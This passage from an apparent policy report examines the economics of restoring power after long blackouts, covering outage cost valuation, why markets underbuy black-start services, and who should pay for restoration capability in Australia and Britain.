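For some businesses, the largest jump in losses comes much earlier. Australia's aluminium industry told the AEMC that metal begins to solidify in a smelter's pots after about 75 minutes without power. After an outage in 2016, the Portland smelter took more than six months to recover its capacity. Restoring its supply after 12 hours instead of 24 would have prevented little of that loss.

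Other costs stop growing. Food spoils only once, and a household that has bought a generator loses much less from each further day. AER therefore values long outages at multiples of its standard figure but caps the residential value at A$3,500, based on the cost of backup supply. A household that uses 15 kWh a day loses about A$460 a day at the average value for New South Wales. At that rate, its loss would reach the cap after seven or eight days and, without the cap, would be almost A$14,000 after 30 days.

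The Justice and Equity Centre (2024), an Australian consumer group, doubts that the multiples reflect what people would pay to avoid outages of more than 12 hours, though it agrees that people find such outages very stressful. It recommends using the standard value, with the cost of alternatives as an upper limit.

The cap has a weakness in a regional blackout. In a study for Alberta, the consultancy Brattle explains that the price of a backup generator sets an upper limit because every customer could buy one. That is reasonable when a storm cuts off one valley, but if millions of people lost power together, shops would run out of generators and filling stations might be unable to pump fuel. A household generator also does not restore the water supply or the telephone network.

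Planners can allow for this by letting the value change over time:

C_max = p × P × (V₁h₁ + V₂h₂ + …)

Each V is the value during a period of h hours. Suppose the yearly chance of a 30-day outage is 1 in 100, and the value is £10,000 per MWh for the first three days. If the value then falls to £2,000 because people adapt, the limit in the 600 MW example is £12 million a year. If it rises to £20,000 because water and medical care fail, the limit is £82 million. Both are far above the £3.1 million budget. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the limits are £1.2 million and £8.2 million, so whether the budget is within the limit depends on how well people would cope.

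AEMC's analysis does not settle this, because it only covers delays of up to 36 hours. AER planned to survey customers who had been through long outages and to produce better values in 2026. The surveys should improve the values for outages of a few days, but few respondents will have spent a month without power.

### Why markets buy too little

In the example above, a station that restores 600 MW 12 hours earlier saves customers £72 million. At £100 per MWh, its owner earns only £720,000 from selling that electricity. If the chance of a blackout is 1 in 100 each year, the expected extra income is £7,200 a year, which would not pay for a serious test. Individual customers have little reason to pay the rest, because a household that paid for a faster restart would get power back no sooner than neighbours who had not.

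An operator therefore has to buy the service for everyone, and it may have few sellers. AEMC describes a shrinking pool of providers in Australia and a significant risk that old stations will close before new ones can replace them. It recommends that AEMO publish what it will need at least ten years ahead, so that developers can include black-start equipment in new plants, which is usually cheaper than adding it later.

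Payment can also create a bad incentive. Australian generators must tell AEMO what their stations could do in a blackout. AEMO worries that owners will understate these capabilities to make AEMO pay for the ones they leave out. Shell Energy worries that AEMO could use the same rules to get services without paying for them. A clear list of what every station must provide for free would limit both problems.

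A power company that replaces staff with AI saves money every day, but customers suffer most of the harm if the company can't restart the grid without AI. The company may not notice until a blackout that its manual skills have faded. A regulator would therefore have to require the independent path and inspect it.

### Who should pay

Australia splits the cost of black-start services equally between generators and the companies that buy electricity for customers. ECD Online's *AEMC's final rule aims to make grid more resilient* reports that local distribution companies in Victoria can now include resilience spending in the plans they submit to the Australian Energy Regulator. The regulator had already accepted A$322 million of such spending by four other network companies, which recover the money through customers' bills.

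The same approach would suit the shared parts of an independent path, such as radios, manual switchgear and drills. Everyone in the region benefits from them, and the full £3.1 million would add less than £1 a year to each customer's bill. British companies supported the national standard provided it did not put any of them at a commercial disadvantage, which is another reason to share the cost.

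A company that chooses to rely on AI should pay for the software checks and the extra practice its staff need. Otherwise the AI would look cheaper than it is, because customers would pay for its backup.

Customers with unusual needs should pay for protection beyond the regional standard. The owner of the Tomago smelter in New South Wales asked for restart plans that would restore its power before its metal solidified. AEMC declined to set special targets for such sites because its standard has to serve all consumers. But it told AEMO to consult state officials, who can advise buying another unit if a sensitive site needs one.

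Taxpayers have a stronger reason to help pay for preparations for an outage of several weeks, which would threaten public health and national security. The government would probably have to pay for part of the emergency response anyway.
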